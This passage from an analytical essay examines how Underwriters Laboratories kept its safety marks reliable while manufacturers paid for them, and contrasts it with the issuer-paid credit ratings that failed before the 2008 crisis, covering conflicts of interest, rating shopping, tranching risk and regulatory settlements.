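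He argued that even the most careful test of a sample could not show what a factory would produce later. He called it a fallacy to judge a large output by one test or one series of tests, and said that doing so was unjust to both the maker and the user.

The manufacturer chooses what to submit and knows when the test is over. He could win approval for a well-made socket and then switch to thinner insulation that saves him half a cent on each one. If he sells a million a year, he gains $5,000, and the original report does not show the change. His rivals must then cut their own costs or lose sales. Merrill thought continuing inspection protected good manufacturers from this kind of competition.

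He stood to gain from the argument, because factory inspection was a large and growing part of his business. But Brearley describes a manufacturer whose experience supports him. The manufacturer had labelled products in twelve plants and believed his own requirements were stricter than the laboratory's. The laboratory's inspectors found that some plants were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors were rejecting defective goods. The manufacturer needed three years to fix the problems. Brearley doesn't name him, so the story is hard to check.

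Regular inspections could not test every product. The 1,000 factories used 40 million labels a year, an average of 40,000 each, and some tests, such as bursting a hose, destroyed the product. For some industries, the laboratory therefore collected goods that had been in use for three months to several years and tested them again. It also bought products on the open market. It sent each manufacturer a table comparing his failures with those of his competitors, who were identified only by letter.

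These checks were partly a defence against fraud. One manufacturer took the labels off approved goods, put them on an inferior grade, and sent the good ones back to be labelled again. The inspectors became suspicious and secretly initialled the samples. When the same goods came back, the inspectors withdrew their approval. The manufacturer later asked to be reinstated, and the laboratory told him he would have to keep two of its inspectors in his factory.

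Merrill gave no figures on whether labelled goods caused fewer fires. Brearley reports that national fire losses grew by more than 1,000% between 1865 and 1922, while the population grew by 200%. Losses might have grown faster without the laboratory, since Americans had far more property and many more electrical devices. Crawford and Goh give the insurers' early work much of the credit for a more recent decline in the number of American homes affected by fire, from over 750,000 in 1980 to about 350,000 in 2023. These totals can't show how much the tests contributed, because too much else changed over the century.

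### The fire-hose suit

In December 1911 the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, which made fire hose, sued the National Board. It alleged that the Board, acting through its agents and other associations, had damaged the company's business and was a monopoly in restraint of trade. Babb told his members that the Board had never been involved in a lawsuit before.

The suit followed a long argument over how to judge rubber. Makers of rubber-covered wire had disputed the standards for five years before they all agreed to work with the laboratory. By May 1912 some hose manufacturers were cooperating too, and all but one of the others were negotiating. A judge had struck out some of the company's allegations, and the Board had appealed to have more removed.

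The collective power that had made the laboratory affordable also made the allegation plausible. A manufacturer whose hose is judged unfairly by one insurer can hope that others will accept it, but not when nearly all of them rely on the same laboratory. The insurers also had a reason to prefer strict standards, because they paid for fires but not for better hose. Brearley insisted in 1916 that no manufacturer had to submit to inspection, but he also wrote that it was becoming hard to sell unlabelled goods to important customers.

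The Board's members had once tried to fix premiums, and several states, beginning with Ohio in 1885, had passed laws against such agreements, so a hose manufacturer could easily see the standards as another attempt to control a market.

The insurers had a good reason for wanting a common standard. Some fire chiefs claimed they could judge rubber by chewing it. When the Parker Building in New York burned, several lengths of hose burst under water pressure, and according to Brearley people died as a result. If every insurer had judged products separately, manufacturers might have had more chances of approval, but this could also have caused the same kind of confusion as the conflicting acetylene reports.

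Such complaints continued long afterwards. *Roofire Alarm Company v. Royal Indemnity Company* (Wilson, 1962), a federal court opinion, describes a suit by a company licensed to sell a small fire alarm. The company alleged that the laboratory had hurt its sales by declining to test the alarm at all, and that an insurer had acted in concert with it.

The early disputes also strained relations between the laboratory and its backers. C. F. Shallcross of the National Board wrote to Merrill about the need to keep the Board out of lawsuits and mentioned quarrels over wire, hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill wanted the laboratory to be independent of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda.

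## Underwriters Laboratories after manufacturers began to pay

Merrill gained some independence from the insurers by charging manufacturers. Manufacturers were already covering a share of the laboratory's operating expenses by 1912, as George Babb's speech in Schulte shows. The insurers' direct support ended a few years later. Underwriters Laboratories itself dates the financial split to 1917, while *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* puts it 22 years after Merrill started his laboratory, which would be 1916. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton 2014) also gives 1916.

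The split may have changed less than these dates suggest. Merrill once complained about press notices in which the National Board said it made large annual contributions to the laboratory's operation, and he warned that the laboratory's published accounts would not support the claim. If he was right, manufacturers were covering most of the running costs before the insurers formally withdrew.

The laboratory was now paid by the firms whose products it judged. Bond issuers later paid rating agencies in much the same way, but the laboratory's marks never collapsed as the ratings did. This history is hard to reconcile with the view that whoever pays for a check decides the result.

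### What a pass was worth

Lytton and the company's history both describe the flat fee, which manufacturers paid whether a product passed or failed, as a safeguard. According to the company's history, about half the products failed, both in 1916 and across the 375,000 that the laboratory estimated it had tested in its first fifty years.

Even with a flat testing fee, the laboratory had a financial incentive to pass products, because only those that passed brought in money for labels and factory inspections. If it earned, for example, $20 from testing a heater and $100 a year from labelling it, passing a bad heater that stayed on sale for five years would bring in $500 more than failing it. The real amounts are unknown, but labels were an important source of income.

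A laboratory could also earn more by failing products, because a manufacturer could often fix a fault with minor changes and pay for another test. A laboratory that wanted more fees might therefore have been too strict. According to Lytton, some manufacturers did complain that Underwriters Laboratories' standards were too high and that this favoured certain companies.

The pass rate shows that the laboratory was willing to reject products from paying manufacturers, but not that it rejected the right ones, since manufacturers may have sent in many early or poor designs.

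During the Depression, the laboratory's income from labels fell by 45% between 1929 and 1932. The laboratory avoided layoffs and pay cuts, but it simplified its standards and dropped mandatory provisions that it considered unnecessary. The company's history presents this as good management, and it may have been. The changes also made certificates easier to obtain when the laboratory needed customers. Without a list of the dropped provisions, it is hard to tell whether safety suffered.

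The laboratory claimed that it did not act as a consultant for products that failed, but this is a weaker safeguard because its early histories disagree about how much help its engineers gave. It certainly did design work during the Second World War, when it worked with manufacturers to develop a fire extinguisher for air-raid wardens and then had to test the more than two million that the government ordered. By 2013, according to Lytton, its commercial units were selling consulting as well as certification.

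### Insurers on the board

The insurers kept control of the laboratory after they stopped funding it. A. G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, joined its board in 1909 and chaired it from 1921 to 1938.

The best evidence that insurers controlled the laboratory comes from a tax dispute. The laboratory reincorporated as a nonprofit in 1936 and argued that its 1937 profit of $183,000 should be exempt from tax. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1943. It found that the laboratory had 17 regular members, and that the National Board had one vote for each of its member companies while every other member had a single vote. Thirteen of the 15 trustees were officers of stock insurance companies. The court concluded that the laboratory was doing "science for the sake of business", that it mainly served these insurers and the manufacturers who paid its "ample fees",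 and that any benefit to the public was incidental.

The laboratory wanted the court to see it as a public service. It lost, but the facts that decided the case against it are also a reason to trust its early marks, because a label on a dangerous product could cost the trustees' companies money. The seats and votes are well documented, but it is only an inference that they made the engineers stricter.

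The laboratory eventually got its tax exemption in 1954. The company's history credits a change Congress made to the tax code, while *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* credits a decision by the Internal Revenue Service.

### Standards, rivals and fires

The laboratory published its standards, which made it harder to secretly favour one manufacturer. Lytton adds that it routinely submitted them to the American National Standards Institute, whose process invited public comment. These safeguards were limited because the laboratory wrote the standards itself, and a published standard can still be too weak for every product it covers.

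Manufacturers also had few other laboratories to try. In 1912, after government investigators found evidence of price fixing at the Wire Inspection Bureau, Merrill took over its inspections and tests. A 1922 article in the laboratory's magazine argued that a monopoly could be justified if nobody else was as competent. Underwriters Laboratories had a near monopoly for most of its existence, according to the company's history.

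Lytton sees more competition, both from other independent laboratories and from rival services offered by underwriters' organisations, fire officials and safety councils. He thinks this competition made the company protective of its reputation. Both accounts may be partly right, because an organisation can worry about rivals even if most of its customers have nowhere else to go.

Having fewer laboratories gives a dangerous product fewer chances to be certified by mistake, even if every laboratory is equally careful. Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a certain dangerous heater. If there is only one laboratory, the manufacturer has a 10% chance of getting a certificate. If there are five and they make mistakes independently, a manufacturer that tries them all has a 41% chance of getting at least one. The claim that this protected American buyers is an inference, and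 confirming it would require records of what manufacturers did with products that Underwriters Laboratories rejected.

According to Lytton, insurers investigated fires for signs that the laboratory had wrongly certified a product or set a standard too low, and told the laboratory what they found. But when the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission began work in 1973, Baron Whitaker, who had become the laboratory's president in 1964, told his employees that accident data had been the "missing link" in making products safer. He said manufacturers usually resisted a change unless someone could show that a product's design had contributed to accidents.

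A danger could remain even after Underwriters Laboratories had identified it. In 1957 a boy in Chicago was electrocuted while plugging in a portable television. The laboratory had already published standards recommending polarised plugs, which fit into a socket only one way round and can keep the set's metal frame from becoming live. After the boy's death, it investigated and recommended polarised plugs for all home appliances.

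### The end of insurer control

In 1967 Congress was considering a national commission on product safety, and the laboratory had reason to fear that the government would take over some of its work. The following year Whitaker announced a reorganisation that opened membership to consumers, government bodies, safety experts and public utilities, and limited any single interest to a third of the board seats. The members and trustees who joined in 1969 included the director of the National Bureau of Standards and a newspaper columnist who wrote for consumers.

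The laboratory's checks became stricter, at least on paper, once insurers no longer controlled it. After surveying consumers and commercial users of equipment, it increased its follow-up inspections of factories from one to four a year. This suggests that control by insurers was not essential. The prospect of losing business to a federal agency may have encouraged the laboratory to be careful, as the insurers once had.

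In 1969 Underwriters Laboratories introduced a clause requiring manufacturers to reimburse it for losses from marking a product that fell short of its standards. If a labelled heater burned down a house and a court ordered the laboratory to pay $200,000, it could recover the money from the manufacturer and would bear the loss only if the manufacturer could not pay. The clause gives manufacturers more reason to keep their products up to standard. But because the laboratory can usually pass on its losses, it has less reason to look for products that fall short.

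In 1975 the new commission invited outside groups to draft a mandatory safety standard for televisions, and it chose the laboratory for the work. The laboratory's employees spent 7,000 engineering hours on it and concluded that no mandatory standard was needed. They may have been right, but the laboratory had a financial interest in that conclusion, because its income came from the voluntary system that federal standards might have replaced.

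### Rival laboratories and a share listing

Federal rules helped preserve the laboratory's position for a time. After Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, the agency's regulations named Underwriters Laboratories as a body that could certify workplace equipment. MET Laboratories, a competitor from Baltimore, successfully sued in the 1980s to have the name removed. The agency then set up a programme to recognise other laboratories, and in 1989 MET became the first to qualify.

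The newcomers could test products against standards that Underwriters Laboratories had spent decades developing. A manufacturer could therefore shop around for a cheaper, faster or less thorough test, but not for a weaker written standard. Competition increased again in 1992, when the United States joined an international scheme under which laboratories in more than 30 countries accepted one another's reports on electrical equipment.

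Underwriters Laboratories had no sales force until the late 1980s. Its engineers set prices, managed the tests and granted the mark, often for clients they had known for years. Loring Knoblauch, who took over in 2001, was its first president from outside the company. He cut 2,400 jobs and hired 2,500 people, so that by 2004 nearly half the staff had been there less than four years. He also added 400 customer-service agents, who largely separated the engineers from their clients.

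The company's history describes the loss of those relationships as regrettable, but that loss may have made the engineers more independent. Losing so many experienced people was a clearer danger to the quality of the work, and the company later rehired some of them.

In 2012 the company created a for-profit arm to compete with for-profit rivals, one of its senior executives told Lytton. The nonprofit parent continued to set standards, promote safety and educate the public, while five for-profit units sold testing, auditing, certification and consulting. In April 2024 the commercial business, now called UL Solutions, listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in an offering that raised about $950 million.

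Separating the people who write the standards from those who sell the tests could protect the standards from commercial pressure. But the engineers who decide whether a product meets the standards now work for a company whose outside shareholders gain when it wins more business.

### Complaints about certified products

By the early 2000s, some competitors and outside experts were saying that the laboratory was too close to the companies whose products it tested and too slow to correct problems. The complaints concerned halogen lamps, sprinklers, smoke detectors and pop-up toasters. According to the laboratory's history, it retested the products and revised its recommendations until everyone involved was satisfied. The laboratory is not a neutral judge of that, and the revisions suggest that at least some of the criticism was valid.

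Another complaint came in 2000, when a Canadian television programme reported that smoke alarms certified by the laboratory's Canadian affiliate did not meet its standard. The affiliate and the public agency Health Canada put 11 models through 192 tests over two weeks, and all of them passed. Consumer groups and members of the national fire protection committee watched the tests, which makes the result more convincing than an internal review would have been.

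A trusted mark also attracts forgers. In 1997 American customs officers seized more than two million products with counterfeit marks. According to the company's history, counterfeits made up less than a hundredth of one per cent of the 14 billion marks on new products that year. That would be fewer than 1.4 million, which is less than the number seized. Two million would still be a tiny share of the total, but it includes only the forgeries that officers caught.

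### Two defences of private standards

Cheit (1990) argued in *Setting Safety Standards* that manufacturers could not easily abandon Underwriters Laboratories. Local building codes often included its standards, and large retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders. Cheit was responding to the many critics who expected private safety standards to be weak because organisations would relax their rules to keep businesses from leaving. Cheit accepted that this might describe trade associations.

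A mark that a building code requires is worth paying for even if it is inaccurate. This kind of value is known as a regulatory licence. The laboratory could be strict without losing manufacturers because they needed the mark, but for the same reason it could also have become careless.

Cheit compared the laboratory with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had adopted about a dozen product standards since 1973. Courts had struck down several of them. The laboratory had more than 500 published standards in force. These counts measure productivity more than quality, but Cheit also examined how well private standards worked in case studies from the 1970s and 1980s. According to Lytton, Cheit found that most of the standards were reasonable, and that the others were more often too strict than too lax. He also thought that testing laboratories worked hard to ensure that labelled products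 complied, partly because they earned money from the work and partly because they feared lawsuits. The reimbursement clause of 1969 would have reduced that fear, at least when the manufacturer could afford to pay.

Cheit was more critical of the research behind the standards. He found that the standards often relied on educated guesses, and he argued that some were too low because the laboratory had invested too little in research. A laboratory that depends on testing fees is likely to have this weakness, because a manufacturer will pay to have its own heater tested but has little reason to fund research that also helps its competitors.

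Lytton thinks the laboratory stayed reliable partly because buyers and insurers wanted trustworthy marks and the laboratory needed to protect its reputation. He also points to the few large organisations that could agree on standards and put pressure on anyone who ignored them. Merrill hired trained engineers, prohibited gifts from clients and moved inspectors between routes in the larger regions so that they would not become careless. Many employees also believed in the work enough to accept lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere.

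Lytton's other example is kosher food. Food companies pay private agencies to certify that their products follow Jewish dietary law, and no insurer backs the checks. The largest agency, the Orthodox Union, certifies about half a million products a year. It investigates about 500 questionable uses of its symbol and takes action in about 50 of those cases. These are the agency's own figures, but New York state inspectors also found few problems. In more than 3,700 visits to nearly 900 kosher food plants between 2005 and 2010, they found four violations of the state's kosher fraud law.

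Other fee-paid certifiers have done much worse. Lytton describes a private food-safety auditor that rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Since some fee-paid certifiers are reliable and others are not, the method of payment cannot fully explain how reliable a certifier is.

Lytton chose two successful certifiers and looked for what they had in common. To know whether those features made them reliable, he would also need to check how many unreliable certifiers shared them. He acknowledges that two examples cannot show that private certification is generally better than government regulation, and that his evidence on the two certifiers' performance is inconclusive.

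People who bear losses also have an important role in his account. Observant Jews watch for mislabelled food because they care about what they eat. He gives the same role in fire safety to insurers, who still paid for fires after they stopped funding the laboratory.

### Whether the mark reduced fires

The great city fires of the 19th and early 20th centuries had largely stopped by the end of the Second World War. The company's history gives its standards part of the credit, which is among the strongest claims made for the laboratory. But cities also improved their water supplies, fire brigades and building codes during those years, so the timing alone cannot show how much the laboratory contributed.

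*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the more specific example of arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking. Underwriters Laboratories investigated the devices in 1995 and introduced a standard for them in late 1996. The national electrical code began to require them in 1999. Engineers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that they could prevent at least half of electrical fires. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

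That is a drop of about 27%, but the figures do not isolate the standard's effect. If the interrupters prevent half the fires in homes that have them, they would have to be in homes that accounted for about 54% of the original fires to explain the whole drop. This seems unlikely, because electrical codes mostly apply to new wiring, and older homes with worse wiring probably account for more than their share of fires. The interrupters may well have helped, but people were also replacing old wiring and appliances during those years.

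Trout and two coauthors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes a standard for AI agents, so they have a stake in the example. A better test would compare fires in similar homes built just before and just after their local code required interrupters, but it would still measure the combined effect of the device and the legal requirement. Researchers would need to compare certified interrupters with uncertified ones to find out what the laboratory's mark added.

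## How issuer-paid credit ratings failed before 2008

Rating agencies sold grades rather than labels like those from Underwriters Laboratories. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA (triple-A) down through AA, A and BBB to D, for a borrower already in default. Plus and minus signs mark the steps in between, and Moody's uses different notation for some steps. Bonds graded BBB- or above are called investment grade. A triple-A bond can still be a bad purchase if it costs too much, because the grade does not depend on the price.

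### From investors' fees to issuers' fees

For about sixty years after John Moody's first ratings, the agencies sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. In the early 1970s, they began to charge issuers and let anyone read the ratings. *SEC's Other Problem* (2002), an article in the magazine Regulation, treats cheap photocopying as the likely main cause of this change, and Cole and Cooley also mention it.

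Photocopying explains why the agencies wanted new customers, but not why issuers agreed to pay for grades they had been getting free. Photocopiers also threatened other publishers of financial data, many of whom kept charging their readers. The Regulation article says financial historians point to the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970. The bankruptcy made the bond market more sensitive to credit quality, and issuers became willing to pay to reassure investors. Even a small effect on interest rates could make a grade worth buying, since lowering the rate on a $100 million bond by a tenth of a percentage point saves the issuer $100,000 a year.

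A third explanation, that regulation created the demand for ratings, seems to explain why issuers kept paying better than why they started. Bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s to decide which bonds banks could hold, so an issuer that hoped to sell to banks needed a good rating. But those rules were more than thirty years old when the agencies began charging issuers, and federal securities regulators did not create an official category of recognised agencies until 1975. The other two explanations fit together well, since copying reduced what investors would pay at about the time that Penn Central gave issuers a reason to pay.

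### Why a poor rating could still be valuable

By the 2000s, a high rating gave an issuer access to investors who could not legally buy its securities without one. The rating served as a regulatory licence, and regulation gave it value just as building codes had given value to Underwriters Laboratories' mark. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) lists several of the rules involved. Banks, insurers and brokers had to hold capital based on the ratings of their assets. Pension funds faced limits based on ratings, and money market funds could buy only securities in the highest grades.

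Suppose a bank wants to sell $100 million of bonds. Investors who are free to buy anything demand 7% interest, but funds restricted to highly rated bonds would accept 6%. A high rating therefore saves the bank $1 million a year. It would save the same amount even if the funds' managers had studied the bonds and thought the rating was wrong, because the funds' restrictions depend on the rating, not their managers' opinions.

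The managers might even welcome a generous grade, as Cole and Cooley argued. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that structured securities, which repackage pools of loans, paid more interest than corporate bonds with similar ratings. A fund whose rules barred it from buying a B-rated company's loans could buy a triple-A security made from a pool of such loans and earn the extra interest. Pagano and Volpin add that some managers had too much incentive to take risks. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's return may prefer the higher interest even if he suspects that the bond is riskier than its grade.

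The rules do not fully explain the demand for triple-A. Money market funds could also hold AA bonds, which had defaulted hardly more often, yet issuers produced far fewer of them. American banks were also not yet required, in mid-2008, to follow Basel II, the new international capital rules that critics often blame. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that many investors used a mental shortcut, regarding only triple-A securities as riskless. If so, issuers had a reason to seek the top grade even when selling to buyers who faced no legal restriction.

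### How mortgages became triple-A securities

In January 2008, twelve companies in the world had a triple-A rating, as did 64,000 structured securities. Pagano and Volpin quote these figures from Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Few mortgage borrowers are as reliable as a triple-A company, so banks could not get the rating by pooling mortgages and selling equal shares in the pool. Instead, they divided the pool's payments into claims, called tranches, and paid the holders in a fixed order.

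A simple pool might hold two $100,000 loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The holder of the senior claim receives the first $100,000 repaid, and so loses money only if both loans default. The holder of the junior claim receives the next $100,000 and loses money if either loan defaults.

If the defaults are independent, the chance that both loans default is 10% × 10%, or 1%. The senior claim is then one-tenth as likely to fail as either loan, while the junior claim is riskier, with a 19% chance of failing. But if the two loans always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time, and dividing the payments makes neither claim safer than the loans. Tranching only changes who bears the expected loss on the whole pool, which is $20,000 in either case.

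Real loans fall somewhere between these extremes. The chance that both default is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each loan's chance of default and r is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent loans to 1 for loans that always default together. With p at 10% and r at only 0.1, the senior claim's risk is 1.9%. An analyst who assumed independence would have put it at 1%, even if he had estimated each loan's risk perfectly.

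Banks then repeated the process with the tranches that were harder to sell. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of bonds, loans or tranches from earlier deals that is divided into tranches. For example, a bank could make a CDO from two of the junior claims, taken from separate pools, and sell a new senior claim that fails only if both junior claims fail. If all four loans are independent, the new claim's chance of failing is 19% × 19%, or about 3.6%. If all four default together, it is 10%, the same as for a single loan. Each round of repackaging therefore depended more heavily on the estimate of correlation.

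Falling house prices were a strong shared cause of mortgage defaults. A borrower who loses his job while prices are rising can sell the house and repay the loan, or borrow more against it. When prices fall, he may owe more than the house is worth, and so may thousands of other borrowers in the same pool.

Pagano and Volpin describe GSAMP-Trust 2006-NC2, a deal that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2006. It held $881 million of subprime mortgages, made up of 3,949 loans to people with weak credit histories or limited paperwork. The bank divided the pool into 17 tranches. Five of them, making up almost 80% of the value, were rated triple-A. Losses would have had to exceed about a fifth of the pool to reach those five. If lenders recovered half of what each defaulting borrower owed, about 40% of the loans would have had to default for that to happen.

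The deal's 555-page prospectus contained reasons to worry, even if that possibility may have sounded remote in early 2006. Almost half the loans were on homes in California or Florida, so falling prices in those two states could hurt much of the pool at once. Only 52% had full documentation of the borrower's income and assets. The lender filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, about a year after the prospectus.

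CDOs were even less diversified. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined those made from asset-backed securities, the type that later did the most damage, and found that on average 70% of their contents were securities based on home loans. Another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that also depended on housing. About three-quarters of them consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. A buyer of several such CDOs could believe he had spread his risk when they depended on the same home loans.

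In 2007 S&P assured investors that a triple-A structured security should have the same credit quality as a triple-A corporate bond. Corporate grades rested on decades of records of how companies with each grade had performed, but analysts graded structured securities largely by simulating their payments. The structured deals were also very similar, so a mistake in an agency's model affected many of them at once.

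### How a bank bought a grade

Underwriters Laboratories charged for testing a product even if it failed, but a rating agency usually earned its full fee only if the issuer used its rating. Preliminary assessments made it easy for issuers to shop for ratings. A bank could ask several agencies how much of a mortgage deal each would rate triple-A, then hire one and pay the others little.

The bank could also change the deal after the preliminary assessment and before the final grade. It could move a few million dollars from one tranche to another, or swap some of the loans, in an afternoon, whereas a company that wants a better rating has to earn more or borrow less, which can take years. Pagano and Volpin argue that agencies could advise issuers on how to barely qualify for a grade, and that the small number of grades made this advice more valuable. Suppose a grade covers every claim with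 a risk of failure between 0.1% and 0.5%. A bank whose senior claim has a risk of 0.1% can enlarge it until the risk reaches 0.49%, and buyers will see the same grade. If every bank does this, most securities with that grade will be near the riskier end of that range.

A bank could use a rating agency's advice to find the least protection for investors that would still earn the rating it wanted. Underwriters Laboratories' engineers also gave advice, according to its early histories, but a manufacturer had to make a better switch to follow it.

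Banks that packaged mortgages were also unusually important customers. *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* (2009), a law review note, argues that the conflict of interest may have been worse in structured finance because so much of the business came from a small group of customers. A manufacturer might issue bonds once in several years, but an investment bank brought many deals, so an agency that offended the bank risked losing many fees rather than one.

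According to Pagano and Volpin, issuance of subprime mortgage securities and CDOs grew from $100 billion in 2001 to more than $1 trillion in 2006. By then, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance and 32% from its traditional work on corporate bonds.

### When an inflated rating pays

The agencies had a ready answer to worries about these fees, which was that nobody would buy ratings from an agency with a bad reputation. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, doubts that this was enough, because an agency's profits also depended on attracting issuers who wanted the highest grade they could get. The argument can be put as a comparison. An agency that cares only about profit gains by inflating a rating when

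F > q × (R + D)

where F is the income it would lose by giving the honest grade, q is the chance that others discover the inflation, R is the future profit it would then lose through a damaged reputation, and D is what it would have to pay in damages and fines.

Suppose an agency that inflates a rating has a 5% chance of being caught, and that being caught would cost it $150 million in lost business and damages. The expected cost of inflating one rating is then $7.5 million. If a company that seldom borrows offers a $500,000 fee and asks for a better grade, the agency does best to refuse. But if the request comes from a bank that brings it 20 deals a year at the same fee and threatens to take them all to a competitor, the agency would lose $10 million in the first year alone by refusing, so it gains by agreeing.

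In *Ratings Reform* (2011), the law professor John Coffee blames the fees together with two conditions that kept the expected cost low. The major agencies shared an oligopoly, which kept R small because customers who were unhappy with one agency had few alternatives. They were also almost immune from legal liability, which kept D small. The regulatory licence reduced R further, because an agency that investors no longer trusted could still issue the grades that regulators required.

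Inflated ratings were also unlikely to be discovered while house prices rose, because very few mortgage securities defaulted, whether or not they deserved their grades. If prices later fell, the competing agencies' ratings would probably fail at the same time, and each agency could blame the housing market.

The same comparison applies to neglect. An agency that puts off improving its model saves the cost of the work and avoids telling its customers that next year's deals will need more protection. This can happen without anyone at the agency believing that a particular rating is too high, which makes it hard to tell dishonest ratings from careless ones. Economists have since tried to establish how much of the failure the payment model caused.

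The formula also treats an agency as one person with a long future, but its employees may leave long before a bond fails. In a December 2006 email that Lynch quotes, a manager who worked on CDOs at one of the agencies told a colleague that the agencies were creating a monster. The manager hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". One email doesn't show how many people at the agencies thought this way, but at least one had serious doubts more than six months before the mass downgrades began.

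### The downgrades

On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime mortgage securities with an original value of $5.2 billion. The same day, S&P announced that it was reviewing 612 subprime mortgage securities, and it downgraded 498 of those two days later. By the end of the month S&P had cut the ratings of more than 1,000 mortgage securities and almost 100 CDO securities. Downgrades had never happened at this pace in American markets.

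Rules that let some investors hold only certain grades had created demand for highly rated securities. When a security was downgraded below those grades, these investors had to sell it and other restricted investors could not buy it, so prices fell partly because of the downgrades themselves.

Moody's downgraded 885 structured tranches in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 6,801 downgrades in 2007 and 29,545 in 2008, though their data run only to September 2008. Nearly a third of the tranches downgraded in those two years, roughly 12,000, had been rated triple-A. Securities based on first mortgages or home equity loans accounted for 64% of all the downgrades.

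The downgrades also became much larger. The average cut was 2.5 steps in 2006, 4.7 in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. A cut of six steps takes a triple-A security down to A-. An agency that had only rated some borderline securities slightly too high would have needed to cut them by one or two steps.

Pagano and Volpin inferred from the price of insuring triple-A mortgage securities against default that the securities lost 70% of their value between January 2007 and December 2008. That fall reflects fear and a shortage of buyers as well as expected defaults, so it does not measure the share of the money that borrowers failed to repay. But investors who had to sell, or to report their assets at market prices, took the loss regardless of how much borrowers later repaid.

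Banks were among the biggest losers, including some that had helped to build the market. By October 2008 Citigroup had written down its CDOs made from asset-backed securities by $34.1 billion, and Merrill Lynch by $26.1 billion. Across the financial institutions that Benmelech and Dlugosz list, such CDOs accounted for $218 billion of $520 billion in write-downs. Firms that knew how the securities were made had evidently not protected themselves, which is hard to explain if everyone in the business knew the ratings were false.

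The agencies lost business rather than principal. Issuers sold 47,055 new structured tranches in 2006 but 6,644 in the first nine months of 2008. Pagano and Volpin report that Moody's earnings before interest and taxes fell from a peak of $1,439 million in 2007 to $683 million in 2009, which was still more than it was earning at the beginning of 2003, before most of the boom. Its return on assets at the low point was 40%, compared with 6% for the financial publisher Reuters. Some of the fall in earnings came from the disappearance of the mortgage market and would have happened to an agency with a perfect reputation, so the penalty for bad ratings was smaller than the total fall.

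### The investigations and settlements

The SEC, the federal securities regulator, issued the first official findings in July 2008 after examining S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Its director of examinations, Lori Richards, said the staff had found shortcomings in every firm's ratings processes and that all three had agreed to broad reforms. The examination covered conduct since 2004 and took almost a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SEC faults credit-rating companies*.

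The examiners also published analysts' emails. In April 2007 one analyst complained that her firm's method captured less than half the risk of a deal, then added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Others doubted that they could properly assess the many complicated securities they received. The emails show overwork and weak methods as much as pressure from issuers. A fee that depends on finishing the rating can contribute to both, because an analyst who asks for another month risks losing the deal.

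The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began a longer investigation that November. It conducted more than 150 interviews and depositions and collected tens of millions of pages of documents. In its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the subcommittee found that the models S&P and Moody's used for mortgage securities and CDOs were out of date and technically deficient, partly because the agencies had spent too little on improving them and partly because they had made wrong assumptions about correlation. Analysts told the investigators that they had relied heavily on these models to predict defaults and losses. The rest of the process, in which analysts judged a deal's legal structure and cash flows, was unclear and subjective.

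Investigators who search millions of pages will find damaging emails at almost any large firm, and they have little reason to publish the dull ones. The findings about the models are stronger evidence than the emails because they concern the method used to produce thousands of ratings and do not depend on what any one employee was thinking.

The agencies' legal protection was incomplete. White, in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, mentions a lawsuit the federal government had recently brought against S&P. The company settled in February 2015, agreeing to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that the likely effect on its relationships with issuers had influenced its decisions about updating its CDO model, but it did not admit breaking the law. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to the Justice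 Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia.

These were large sums, but they came late. Moody's paid $864 million, about 60% of its annual earnings before interest and taxes at their 2007 peak. Discounted at 8% a year, a payment of that size ten years away would have been valued at about $400 million. If Moody's managers had thought in January 2007 that there was a one-in-four chance of ever having to pay, the expected cost would have been about $100 million, less than a month's earnings at the peak.

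## Did the payment model cause the inflated ratings?

When S&P settled with the government, it acknowledged that its relationships with issuers had influenced its decisions about a model. This shows that fees could affect ratings, but not how much of the inflation they caused. Issuers may also have shopped for the best grade, regulated investors may have wanted high grades, accurate or not, and the agencies may have made honest mistakes.

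These explanations predict different patterns. If agencies favoured the issuers who paid them, ratings should have risen when an agency began charging issuers, and the biggest customers should have received the best grades. If issuers shopped for ratings, securities with a single rating should have done worse than similar securities with two or three, because one good rating may have been all the issuer could find. If regulation drove demand for high grades, inflation should have been worst where a rule made them valuable. Honest mistakes should have been about as large for small customers as for big ones, and should have continued when there was no fee to win.

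More than one explanation can be true. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that if an agency's model is too lenient and everyone knows it, issuers will seek out that agency.

### When S&P began charging issuers

Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the safety of bonds cannot easily explain this change, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

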